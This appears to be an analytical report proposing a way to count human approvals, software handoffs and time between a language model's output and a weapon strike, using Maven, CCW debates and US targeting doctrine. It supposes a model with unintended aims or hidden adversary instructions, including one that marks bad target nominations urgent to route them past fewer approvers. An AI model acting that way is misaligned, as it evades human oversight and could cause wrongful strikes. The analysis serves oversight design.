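# Counting human decision points between a language model's output and a weapon effect

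## What the count measures and where the idea comes from

Armed forces now use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the systems they use to analyze intelligence, plan operations and direct strikes. How close a model is to a weapon depends on what happens to its text afterwards. People may have to approve the text, other programs may have to convert it, and minutes or weeks may pass before a munition lands. Counting these steps describes the distance in a way that others can check.

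The phrase "human in the loop" can truthfully describe both of the following uses of a language model. In the first, an intelligence analyst asks a model to condense a night's reports into one page, reads the page, and uses a line from it in an assessment. Other staff read the assessment, and one of them may later propose a target, which more people examine before a commander approves an attack. In the second, an operator types an instruction, and a model converts it into commands that go straight to an armed drone. The phrase doesn't specify how many humans are involved, whether any of them sees what the model wrote, or whether they can still stop an attack.

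The count runs from the model output (the text or software command the model produces) to the weapon effect (a munition striking or detonating). Any place between the two where a person can stop the output is a decision point. The result has three parts, written (A, H, T). A is the number of blocking approvals, the decision points where nothing proceeds until a person says yes. H is the number of software handoffs, where the output passes from one program or data format to another. T is the time from output to effect. All three describe the permitted path with the fewest approvals, because one path is enough for a bad output to lead to a weapon effect. In the drone case above, A is zero even though an operator typed the instruction, because the operator did so before the model wrote anything and nobody reviews the commands afterwards.

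### What the model produces, and for whom

A language model's output can be prose for a person to read, or a command in a fixed format, such as a database query or a completed form, that another program carries out without anyone reading it. The same model can produce either, depending on the software engineers have connected to it and the permissions they have given it. The number of human decision points between its output and a weapon effect therefore depends on the whole system, not on the model alone.

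The best-documented American arrangement is the Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's main AI-enabled software for targeting and command. Palantir builds MSS, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the think tank CSIS, MSS puts drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. A user can pick a detected target, compare the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

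Much of the AI in MSS consists of computer-vision models that find and label objects in the video and a recommendation algorithm that ranks the aircraft or launchers that could hit them. Language models are connected through a separate Palantir layer, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which used Anthropic's Claude at the time of the CSIS explainer. By then, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS could not tell which company's model would replace it. A and H would not change if the new model had the same connections and permissions.

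Four roles cover most of what a language model might do in such a system.

- **Summarization.** The model condenses material that people or sensors have collected, or answers questions about it. One MSS tool, Maven Threads, lets users run analyses on documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described language models taking in thousands of computer-vision detections and finding patterns in them over time.
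- **Course-of-action planning.** The model drafts one or more candidate plans, which officers call courses of action, for a commander to choose between. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about conditions on a battlefield, received proposed courses of action and moved parts of the plan forward from the same window. The scenario was notional at the time, though it fits Batir's later description of what language models do in MSS.
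- **Target nomination.** The model proposes a particular person, object or place for attack. A Palantir blog post of March 2026 described drone detections going into a language-model agent, which then recommended next steps. A recommendation of that kind becomes a nomination once it names something to strike.
- **Asset tasking.** The model assigns a particular aircraft, launcher or drone to a target and gives it its orders. In the public MSS demonstrations a human user gives the order, after the recommendation algorithm has ranked the options.

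The roles of summarizing, planning and nominating can overlap. A summary that mentions a building's coordinates can become a nomination if the next person copies them into a target list, and a single agent may perform all three roles in one session. Assigning a role to each output, based on what the next recipient does with it, is safer than assigning one to the whole product.

### Why the distance matters

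Language models make mistakes in text that reads well. A model may swap two digits in a grid reference, merge two people who share a name, or report as confirmed something labeled a rumor in the source. An analyst who still has the original reports has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. A drone that receives the text directly may strike within seconds of the mistake.

The other worry is a model that pursues aims its users did not intend, whether because of its training or because an adversary hid instructions in a document the model read. Ordinary mistakes are random with respect to the checks, so a reviewer who compares coordinates with imagery will catch a good share of them. An output that serves an unintended aim may be most plausible exactly where reviewers look, so approvals are likely to protect less against it. Approvals and delay still stand between the output and the strike,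 but delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the output again and has the power to stop it.

The count describes how much depends on the model being right. It does not measure risk, since a very reliable model with no human approvals after it might cause fewer wrongful strikes than a poor one with four.

Armed forces buy these systems largely to shorten the distance. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps used MSS in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models add a fivefold gain in targeting speed to the tenfold gain from computer vision. These figures do not show a similar fall in the number of approvals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has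 said that 97 percent of the time in the older process was spent gathering data, so most of the missing staff may never have approved anything. A cut in staff can leave A unchanged, or it can remove the people who were best placed to spot a mistake. Telling which has happened requires tracing the path from the model's output to the weapon effect.

### From touchpoints to distributed control

The idea of looking for human control at several points, instead of in one operator, took shape in Geneva in 2018, when states were discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Before the April meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental groups, urged states to identify the "touchpoints" of human–machine interaction through which people could exercise control.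 In August the United Kingdom submitted a working paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints*, which appears among the session's papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. According to its subtitle, the paper covers human control over both "weapon development and targeting cycles".

The chair of the talks, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, drew the touchpoints on what delegates came to know as the "sunrise slide". The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) numbers them from zero to five:

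0. political decisions taken before development starts
1. research and development of the weapon
2. tests, evaluation and formal certification
3. fielding the weapon, training its users, and command and control
4. using the weapon or calling off its use
5. a review once the weapon has been used

Some delegations wanted the scheme because they distrusted any "silver bullet" such as the idea of a human in the loop. ICRAC (2018), a committee of academics who work on robot arms control, told the April meeting that phrases like "human in the loop" could not capture how people control weapons. Many delegations thought the group should study the "qualitative and quantitative dimensions" of control at each touchpoint. This was the closest delegations came to asking for a number, and the group's agreed conclusions do not include one.

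Most of these touchpoints are excluded when the count starts from a particular model output. An engineer who tested a system last year, for example, cannot stop a sentence it writes today. In response to the criticism that spreading control weakens it, delegations said that accountability applies at every touchpoint. But someone can be accountable for a strike without being able to stop it, and the count covers only the points at which someone can stop it.

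Critics at the time made a similar point about weapons in general. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) thought the Dutch "wider loop" proposal, under which commanders exert the required control when they plan an attack, was too permissive. In its *Letter to the UK government* (2020), the British campaign group Article 36 worried that the UK view of control relied too heavily on early research and development, and asked for more attention to specific battlefield decisions. This may be slightly unfair to the British position, because Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response?*, found that UK statements also treated limits on target types, on the place and duration of use, and on the number of times a system may apply force as forms of human control. Those limits matter considerably in practice, but commanders usually set them before any particular output exists, so they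 constrain what the model's text can lead to without anyone having looked at that text.

Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam, made the argument that did most to move attention from the person who releases the weapon to the organization behind the strike. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons*, an August 2018 post on the Red Cross (ICRC) law blog, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound. The strike is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff plan far enough ahead to schedule a strike in an order. Before take-off, intelligence personnel, legal advisers and a commander have vetted the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to the zone from which the GPS-guided bombs can reach the compound, and presses the release switch when the computer suggests the moment. The night is overcast with heavy rain, and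 the pilot most likely never sees the target. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis at any stage, and may strike without asking for approval in flight because the expected harm to civilians is low.

Ekelhof thought that whether the pilot exercises meaningful human control was probably the wrong question, and that one should ask how the military organization controls its critical targeting decisions. Ekelhof drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, though the post walks through a single mission. In that mission, several people hold parts of the control at different times, and some of them approve a target before anyone has chosen a weapon. The pilot's part can be quite different in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late to be scheduled. The crew may then get so little information that they do not know what kind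 of target they are attacking.

Counting only the people in the cockpit would give a total of one, the person who knows least about the target. The example in Ekelhof's ICRC post has no language model, but adding one shows why it matters where the count starts. If a model wrote the description of the compound that headquarters vetted, the vetting comes after the model's output, and the officers who do it can catch an error. If a model instead made an error while copying the approved target into the coordinate file that the pilot loads, the same careful vetting happened before the error existed, and only the pilot, who is flying through cloud, is left to notice it.

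Larry Lewis of the research organization CNA raised an older doubt about how much the last human adds. At a side event that Ekelhof moderated in April 2018, he said that broader human involvement may be better than having a human decide the final engagement (Digital Watch, *The human-machine relationship*, 2018). One of his examples was the Patriot air-defense system, which prompts its operator to approve a launch. An operator approved a launch against an aircraft wrongly classed as hostile, and the missile killed the pilot, yet that approval would still count as one human decision point.

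### What the SIPRI and ICRC report added

Two years later, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) made the fullest attempt to turn these ideas into practical requirements. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* was a joint study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They divided human control into four questions: who exercises it, over what, when, and how. Under "how" they described three kinds of control: on the weapon itself (what it may attack, where and for how long), on its surroundings (for instance, keeping civilians out of the area), and through the interaction of people and machine. They expected most situations to need a combination of all three.

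They accepted Ekelhof's picture of control spread along a chain of command, but wrote that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use, where people can judge the specific attack in its circumstances. This supports counting decision points forward from the model's output. It also shows how such a count can mislead, since five approvals in the week before a strike do not show that anyone looked at the street on the day itself.

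Boulanin and colleagues also set out a scale of how people choose targets, adapted from earlier work by Daniele Amoroso and others. At one end, users deliberate before every use of force. Further along, users choose from a list the system offers, or must approve a target it selects. At the far end, the system selects and attacks unless a user intervenes. The count also distinguishes required approval from the option to intervene, and only required approval adds to A. Boulanin and colleagues warn that when approval amounts to rubber-stamping the machine's calculation, a system may in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one, and this warning applies to the count too.

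All of this work starts from a weapon and examines where people control it. The SIPRI and ICRC report defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which excludes a model that writes summaries. In 2018, according to the United Nations report, delegations raised the link between lethal systems and "non-lethal decision support" and debated whether their mandate covered "a learning system that offers options". More recent writing examines decision support in more depth. HCSS (2025), from a think tank in The Hague, warns that such tools may reduce a commander's judgment of proportionality to a numerical computation. Proportionality is the legal test that weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. A count of approvals would miss this problem because it concerns the quality of a single approval.

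The UN report, Ekelhof's post, and the SIPRI and ICRC study do not count human decision points from a model's output to the strike, so the counting rules that follow are not a published standard. They take the idea of distributed control from Ekelhof and the distinction between approval and veto from Boulanin and colleagues. The starting point, the three-part count and the rule of taking the path with the fewest approvals are additions to that literature, and readers can judge them by how well they handle real cases.

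## How to draw the path and decide what counts

Two people who count the approvals on the same system ought to get the same number. For that they have to agree on where the path starts and stops, which routes to include, and which of the people along the way can really stop anything. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model output: one piece of text or one command, in the form in which it left the model.
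2. Fix the end point, which is the weapon effect, and note the last moment at which anyone could still call the weapon off.
3. List every permitted path between the two, including the urgent and backup ones.
4. Mark each person, each program and each delay on every path.
5. Report (A, H, T) for the path with the fewest blocking approvals, and beside it the same three figures for the path the unit normally uses.

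Safety engineers do something similar when they work out how a plant or a spacecraft could fail, and several of the rules below are based on their methods.

### Where the path starts and stops

Each count starts from a single model output. Suppose a model drafts a target nomination, a commander approves it, and the software then calls the model again to turn the nomination into a strike message. The commander's approval counts for the draft but not for the message, because the message did not exist when the commander gave it. When a model writes at two points in a system, each output has its own count, and the system's count is the lower of the two.

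An order that a person gives before the model produces its output, like the typed instruction to the armed drone, does not add to A. Even a detailed order, such as one to strike any rocket launcher in a named valley, does not count, because the person who gave it has not seen which object the model took for a launcher.

Standing approvals, the permissions and limits that people set in advance, are also upstream. They affect the count only indirectly, by determining which paths exist. For example, an urgent path with two approvals exists only because someone wrote a rule that allows it.

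The end point could be the moment the weapon leaves its launcher or aircraft, the last chance to abort, or the impact. The choice hardly matters for a GPS-guided bomb, because nobody can call it back after release and the possible end points differ only by the time it takes to fall. The choice matters much more for a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it gets a target. In a hypothetical case, an officer approves the launch 10 minutes after the model output, and the drone takes off at once. It circles for 20 minutes, an operator confirms the target, and the drone dives for 30 seconds. The operator can abort the attack until 5 seconds before impact.

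| End point | A | T |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 | 10 min |
| Last chance to abort | 2 | 30 min 25 s |
| Impact | 2 | 30 min 30 s |

The count runs to impact because stopping at launch would hide the operator's approval and leave nothing to count if a model changed the drone's target in mid-air. The last chance to abort is noted beside the count, because nobody can use the time after that. For example, a missile that flies for an hour without a data link adds an hour to T but does nothing to help anyone catch a mistake. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), British guidance that a joint group of industry and regulators wrote after the 2005 Buncefield depot explosion, applies the same idea to overfilled fuel tanks. It measures an operator's time to answer an alarm only until the process goes "beyond the point of no return".

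### Finding and marking the paths

A permitted path is one that the rules in force allow and the software supports. The list of permitted paths should include procedures for urgent targets, for a lost radio link and for nights when a deputy stands in, but not access through a stolen password. If the software would let an item skip an approval that the rules require, the count should include a note saying so, because that approval depends only on people following the rules.

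NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) distinguishes between methods that work backward from an unwanted event to its causes and methods that work forward from a cause to its effects. Both are worth using here. Tracing forward from a model's summary leads to its usual readers. Tracing backward from a munition leads to the coordinates it carried, the people who could enter them and where those people got them, which may include a chat message or a shared map that isn't on any official diagram.

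For each person on the path, the record should include their role, what is on the screen, and what happens if they do nothing. For each delay, it should include the length and whether anyone works on the item during it. Review time, the time a person has to examine one item, has to be measured separately. T may be a minimum, a typical value or a single observed case, and the record should state which.

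Steps inside a single program don't count as software handoffs. Palantir's *Blocks*, a manual page for its function-building tool, describes a function as a set of blocks that each do one thing. An engineer could split the same job into three blocks or thirty, so counting every block would make H depend on the engineer's habits. Each handoff can drop a label such as "unconfirmed" or change the coordinate format, so a high H is not a safety margin.

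A person who retypes coordinates from one screen into another makes one handoff, but adds to A only if they have the authority to reject the target. When MSS took over the work of eight or nine separate systems, H presumably fell. Whether A also fell depends on whether any of the people who had moved detections between those systems could have refused to pass one on.

### What makes an approval blocking

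An approval adds one to A if it meets three conditions:

- The person sees this item, and not only a total or a status light.
- The person can refuse it, which takes both authority and a working control.
- If the person says nothing, the item stops.

A veto window fails the last condition, which matters when the reviewer is away, asleep or cut off by jamming. Suppose a reviewer is unavailable for 20 percent of items and misses 10 percent of the bad ones they review. With a blocking approval, a bad item gets through only when the reviewer is present and misses it, which happens 8 percent of the time. With a veto window, it also gets through whenever the reviewer is unavailable, which raises the total to 28 percent. A veto window therefore adds nothing to A. This is a little harsh, since a ten-minute veto window with an alert officer may stop more bad strikes than a blocking approval from a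 tired one, so the record still lists the window separately, with its length.

A notification tells someone about a strike without giving them a way to stop it. A copy of the order emailed to a legal adviser is a notification unless the adviser can stop the strike.

Checks that people make out of habit don't count, because the item still moves on when the colleague who usually glances at it is on leave. The Process Safety Leadership Group likewise gave no significant credit to checks outside a formal procedure at fuel depots, partly because such checks can change over time without anyone reviewing the change.

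In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) set out and judged five levels of control, adapted from research on how people supervise machines. The scale distinguishes required approval from veto. The last column shows how each level is counted when the program's selection is a model output.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict | Adds to A |
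|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | 1, if the model's item is among the things the person weighs |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Could be acceptable, with real deliberation | 1 |
| 3 | Must approve a target that a program selects | Unacceptable | 1 |
| 4 | Has a restricted time to veto | Unacceptable | 0, listed as a veto window |
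| 5 | Nothing | Unacceptable | 0 |

A does not distinguish between an arrangement that Sharkey considered ideal and one he rejected. He objects to level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests without looking for contrary evidence. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Level 2 has a milder form of the problem, because people may simply take the top entry of a ranked list. Writing the level next to each approval, as in "A = 2, both at level 3", would show which arrangement was counted.

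The level applies to each decision point, not to the weapon or the software as a whole. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, collects complaints about the best-known scale of this kind, the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected, and a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board called them "unproductive" as a basis for planning development. Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to automation forces a trade-off, when a good design can have plenty of both. A simpler problem is that no one level fits a whole strike path, since the analyst may choose from a list while the commander approves a single selection. Amoroso and Tamburrini used a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels to prescribe the control required for each use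 of a weapon. This is more specific than one level per weapon, but a single use can still involve several people at different levels.

Informed people sometimes disagree about which level a system was at. Larry Lewis described the Patriot air-defense system as prompting its operator to approve a launch, which would make A equal to one. The Patriot also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three pilots. Sharkey cites these as errors caused by a fast veto, which would make A zero. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how the crew had set the system and what it would have done if nobody had touched the controls.

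### Batches, double signatures and automatic approval

Suppose an officer signs a list of 40 targets. Each target has its own count, so the signature adds one to the A of every target on the list, provided the officer saw each entry. If the officer saw only a line reading "40 launchers, low expected civilian harm", the signature adds nothing to any target's A. An officer who can only accept or reject the whole list still passes the test, but must give up 39 other targets to refuse a doubtful one. The record should mention this restriction and the size of the batch.

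Counting by item also avoids a dispute over what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes (2021) note that Article 36 called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", while other actors have used the term differently. A commander might regard the 40 strikes as one attack, but the count is the same either way.

Two signatures by one person count once. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of the engineering method, gives the general arithmetic. If a system fails only when two parts fail, and each fails with probability 0.1, the chance of failure is 0.01 when the parts are independent but 0.1 when they are the same part drawn twice. An officer who signs as head of targeting and again as acting commander is the same part drawn twice. For the same reason, the simplest approach the Process Safety Leadership Group recommends is to assume that an operator whose mistake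 started the trouble will not respond correctly to the alarm that follows. Two different people add two to A, even though it is difficult to show that operators are independent, as Chambers (2016) of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory pointed out.

Software that approves items automatically, including a second language model that reviews the first one's work, adds nothing to A, however strict it is. It adds to H if the item passes into a separate program. A step that approves an item by default when nobody answers within ten minutes is a veto window, even if the interface labels it an approval.

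A single setting can determine whether a person must approve a language model's proposed changes. Palantir's *AIP Logic* documents a commercial tool for building functions that call a language model and can change records in the Ontology, Palantir's shared store of data about real objects. The changes can be "automatically applied or staged for human review". According to Palantir's *Getting started*, when builders test a function, the proposed changes appear on screen but take effect only when an action or an automation calls the function. If changes are staged, users can inspect the reasoning behind each one, and the software applies it once they approve, according to Palantir's *AIP features*. Turning staging off removes this blocking approval without changing the function or the model. These pages describe changes to data, with examples from customer service and supply chains, and do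 not show which setting any military user has chosen.

User permissions are standing approvals, because someone grants them before the output exists, but they are easy to mistake for approval of a particular output. In Palantir's AIP Logic, a language model can only request an operation, and the software carries it out within the permissions of the user who started the function. Palantir warns in its manual that the access rules limiting what the model can read do not limit what it writes. One user can also set off many outputs with a single click, since a function can loop through a list and change every object on it. The click comes before all of those changes, so it is not a check on any of them.

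### Data that reaches the weapon, and claims that reach a person

Some model text reaches the weapon as data. For example, a model writes a grid reference into a form, a database copies it into an order, and a launcher loads it. The analyst traces the grid reference along this path and counts everyone who had it on screen and could have refused.

Other text works by changing what someone believes. Suppose a model's summary states that the families have left a compound. An analyst believes this and describes the compound as empty in an assessment. The claim can then lead to a strike even if none of the model's own words go beyond the analyst. To count the decision points in this case, one writes the claim as a single sentence and follows it through documents and meetings. An approver counts if the claim, in any wording, is in front of them to accept or reject at the time of approval.

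In this example, the analyst counts because nobody can use the assessment until the analyst signs it. A legal adviser who reads "assessed as empty" in the target folder also counts, because the adviser can ask how anyone knows. The commander doesn't count, because the commander sees only the rating "expected civilian harm: low", which relies on the claim about the families but doesn't state it. Three people approved the strike, but A for this claim is two. A would still be two if the commander had read the summary earlier and then approved a folder that did not mention the families. In that case the summary would affect the strike through the commander's approval, so the approval could hardly also serve as a check on the summary.

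A commander's power to refuse the strike for any reason is not enough to count toward A, even though a refusal would stop the false claim along with everything else. If it were enough, A would always equal the number of signatures on the strike, whatever the model had got wrong. Chemical engineers already accept that a safeguard's credit depends on the failure in question. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a consultancy's note on deciding which protections at a plant deserve credit, states that a safeguard may qualify for one hazard scenario and not for another.

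The same rule covers an approver who sees only a later product built on the model's text, and the test is whether the mistake is visible in that product. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a checker who correctly confirms that a valve is closed but does not confirm that it is the right valve. Likewise, an officer can confirm that the coordinates match the building in a photograph even though the model chose the wrong building.

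A single output can take both routes if one reader copies its coordinates and another believes its description of the site. Each route gets its own count, and the lower count is the result. T is less informative for a belief than for data, because a claim may stay in a file for months before anyone acts on it.

### Code that people approve once

A language model can also influence strikes by writing part of the targeting software. Engineers review the code, test it and approve its release, and the program then runs for every strike until someone replaces it. Here the code is the model output, and the engineers' approvals count as human decision points because the code existed when they reviewed it and they could have refused it. But these approvals happen only once, perhaps months before a given strike.

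Whether the people who approve individual strikes also count depends on the fault. Suppose two engineers approve a system's code and three officers approve each strike. If the code shifts every target by two kilometers and the officers' map shows the shifted position, they could notice that the marker is in an empty field, so A is five. If the code instead drops a hospital from the list of protected sites, the only sign is a missing warning. The officers see an ordinary strike request, so A is two. This case fits Sharkey's description of fast, automatic judgment, in which people build a coherent story from the evidence in front of them and disregard what is missing.

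The lower figure is the one to report, and it helps to specify that it consists of two one-time approvals and none for individual strikes. At the pace of the first day of the war in Iran, one release of the software could affect a thousand strikes within 24 hours.

Whether this happens in MSS is unknown. CSIS says the government might be using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the system's software, but neither the government nor its contractors have publicly said so. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding. CSIS takes his remarks to mean that the government is at least considering AI-written code. CSIS also cites Maven Logic, an MSS tool that Palantir describes as a "no-code development tool" for functions "powered by LLMs". It says this description is consistent with AI-written code,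 "though not definitive proof".

Maven Logic looks like weak evidence for that. Palantir describes its commercial AIP Logic in nearly the same words, and there people assemble the function themselves, while the model answers a prompt each time the function runs. If Maven Logic works the same way, it puts new model outputs into everyday operations rather than having a model write the software. The count differs too, because engineers who approve AI-written code have seen the model's output, while people who approve a function that will call a model later are giving a standing approval before that output exists, so each run starts a new count at zero.

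### A worked example

In a hypothetical unit, a language model reads drone detections and writes target nominations. One nomination is for a rocket launcher at a grid reference. Most nominations follow a routine path, but the unit's rules allow an urgent path if a target seems about to move.

| | Routine path | Urgent path |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking approvals | target analyst, imagery specialist, legal adviser, head of targeting, commander | duty officer, commander |
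| Veto windows | none | legal adviser, 3 minutes |
| Software handoffs | into the nomination form, the target database, the strike order and the aircraft's mission file | into the nomination form and a message to the aircraft |
| (A, H, T) | (5, 4, 26 hours) | (2, 2, 12 minutes) |
| Share of nominations | 95% | 5% |

The reported count is (2, 2, 12 minutes). The usual path, (5, 4, 26 hours), and the three-minute veto window are listed beside it. The unit could truthfully say that 95 percent of nominations get five approvals, or that the average is 4.85, but fault-tree analysis helps explain why it should report two.

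Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, is the classic introduction. A fault tree starts from the event one wants to avoid, here a strike on a wrong nomination, and breaks it down into causes joined by two main kinds of gate. With an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough, while an AND gate requires all of them. A wrong nomination can lead to a strike by the routine path or the urgent path, so an OR gate joins the two paths. Every approver on a path has to let the nomination through for the strike to happen, so an AND gate joins the approvals on each path.

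A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the unwanted event, and it is minimal if every member is necessary. Leaving aside the model's own error and the choice of path, this tree has two minimal cut sets. In one, all five routine approvers miss the error; in the other, the duty officer and the commander both miss it. Ruijters and Stoelinga write that a cut set with too few elements may indicate a weakness in the system. The measure A is the size of the smallest cut set when only people are counted.

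A made-up example shows how the few nominations on the urgent path can account for most wrong strikes. If each approver misses one wrong nomination in ten, independently of the others (a generous assumption), the routine path's five approvers let through 1 wrong nomination in 100,000, and the urgent path's two let through 1 in 100. With 5 percent of nominations on the urgent path, about 51 of every 100,000 wrong nominations end in a strike, and about 98 percent of those took the urgent path. An estimate based on the average of 4.85 approvals would be between one and two strikes. Adding a third approver to the urgent path would cut the total by almost 90 percent, while adding a sixth to the routine path would cut it by less than 2 percent.

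Cut sets also save work. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, finding the small ones is often enough, because the components of a large one are unlikely to all fail at once. Here, once someone has found a path with two approvals, only a path with one or none could lower A. One place to look for such a path is the night shift. If the rules let the duty officer also sign for the commander, one person provides both signatures on the urgent path and A drops to one.

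The same tree also shows who could prevent the strike. NASA describes how to turn a fault tree into a success tree, which shows how to prevent the unwanted event. The commander is on both paths, so a commander who catches the error stops the strike on either one. If the commander misses the error, the duty officer and at least one of the other four routine approvers must catch it to block both paths.

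The 5 percent share is reassuring only if the choice of path is unrelated to the error. In many systems the nomination form would have an urgency field, which the model might well fill in. A model pursuing an unintended aim could mark every bad nomination as urgent. All of them would then take the path with two approvals, and 1 in 100 would end in a strike even if the approvers were no easier to fool than before.

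## The approvals a US strike passes through without a language model

The unit in that example is hypothetical. Judging whether a language model has shortened the path to a weapon effect also requires a count for a real force that doesn't use a language model. The United States publishes enough of its targeting doctrine to reconstruct that path. The doctrine gives no total, so the totals here come from applying the counting rules to the published steps.

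A strike without a language model has no model output to start from, so the baseline starts from the item a model might one day write. That item is the first description of a particular object as a possible target, whether in a folder, a message or a radio call. The person who gives that description doesn't add to A, because a model would take that person's place. If a model writes the description and the analyst who used to write it now has to approve it, A rises by one, even though the same people look at the target as before. A count one higher than the baseline may therefore reflect no extra protection.

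### How current the doctrine is

The most detailed public account is the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which explains how an air headquarters picks targets and assigns aircraft to them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* covers all the services and takes precedence where the two conflict. This report uses the 2018 edition of the joint publication, which a later edition has replaced.

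The steps seem unchanged. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, covers the same six-phase cycle, air tasking cycle and six steps for urgent targets. In the seven-hour final exercise, students prepare a briefing for the joint force commander's approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), an instruction from June, still refers to the Air Force publication as guidance. But the detailed rules on who may approve what could differ between the 2018 joint edition and its successor.

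Doctrine is also less binding than the word suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise, and much of the Air Force text describes what staff "should" do. So the count for a particular unit has to come from that unit's own orders.

### Two cycles that run side by side

The joint targeting cycle has six phases:

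1. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, sets objectives and priorities.
2. Staff develop individual targets and rank them.
3. Staff work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect on each target.
4. The commander decides which targets to approve, and staff assign forces to them.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results.

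Phase 1 produces standing approvals, and phase 6 comes after the weapon effect, so all the decision points to be counted fall in phases 2 to 5.

The air component commander, who runs air operations for the joint force commander, has a closely linked air tasking cycle, also with six stages: setting objectives and guidance, developing targets, choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, producing the order, executing it, and assessing the results. Its main product is the air tasking order, which lists each unit's targets, weapons and attack times. According to the U.S. Air Force, an order usually takes 72 to 96 hours to develop and covers 24 hours of operations. The cycles overlap, so a headquarters usually works on five orders at once, from one that is still a set of objectives to one whose results the staff are assessing.

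Deliberate targeting covers the targets included in such an order. The Air Force warns against equating it with fixed targets, or dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Staff can also plan an on-call mission, for example against a building that becomes a target only when a particular person arrives.

These figures give a first estimate of T. A target that enters the cycle at the start of a 72-hour development period and is first on the schedule waits 72 hours. One that enters a 96-hour cycle and is last on the schedule waits 120 hours. A target that enters just in time to make the list might wait only about a day and a half, because staff usually begin matching aircraft to targets no later than 36 hours before the order takes effect. Staff also develop many targets before a war begins, so a target's folder may be years old when someone acts on it.

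### From the target folder to the commander's list

The table follows one target through a deliberate strike. The last column applies the three conditions for a blocking approval.

| Step | Who acts | What it covers | Does it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Targeteers, who are specialists in analyzing targets | One target | Not counted, because they write the item |
| Vetting | Analysts from the intelligence community | One target | Yes |
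| Validation | The targeting team at the air operations center | One target | Yes |
| Collateral damage estimate | Analysts using standard software | One target with one weapon | No, but it can change who must approve |
| Legal advice | Judge advocates, the military's lawyers | One target or a list | No |
| Approval of the prioritized list | The joint force commander or a delegate | A list | Yes |
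| Approval of the air attack plan | The air component commander | A day's missions | Yes |
| Writing the air tasking order | A production team | A day's missions | No |
| Unit-level checks | Mission planners and intelligence specialists | One target | Not by doctrine alone |
| Release | The aircrew | One target | Yes |

Target development starts by treating the enemy's military as a system. Targeteers look for parts that are both important to it and open to attack, such as a junction in a power grid that also feeds an air-defense network. They keep an electronic folder of what they know about each target, including its location, its function, images of the site and any concerns about nearby civilians. The count of human decision points follows this folder.

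In vetting, intelligence analysts assess whether the information behind the folder is accurate. In validation, the targeting team considers whether an attack would be lawful, would serve the commander's objectives, might cause political trouble, or would destroy something that friendly forces are secretly exploiting. Validation also includes a check that the target still matters to the enemy, and staff repeat it until the strike. But for most validation questions, the team assumes the folder's facts are correct, so vetting is the step most likely to reveal that a warehouse listed as holding missiles really holds grain.

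During validation, staff also compare the target with the no-strike list, which names protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Striking anything on that list requires approval at the national level. Because staff are comparing two sets of records, this check can't detect a hospital that is missing from the list and mislabeled in the folder.

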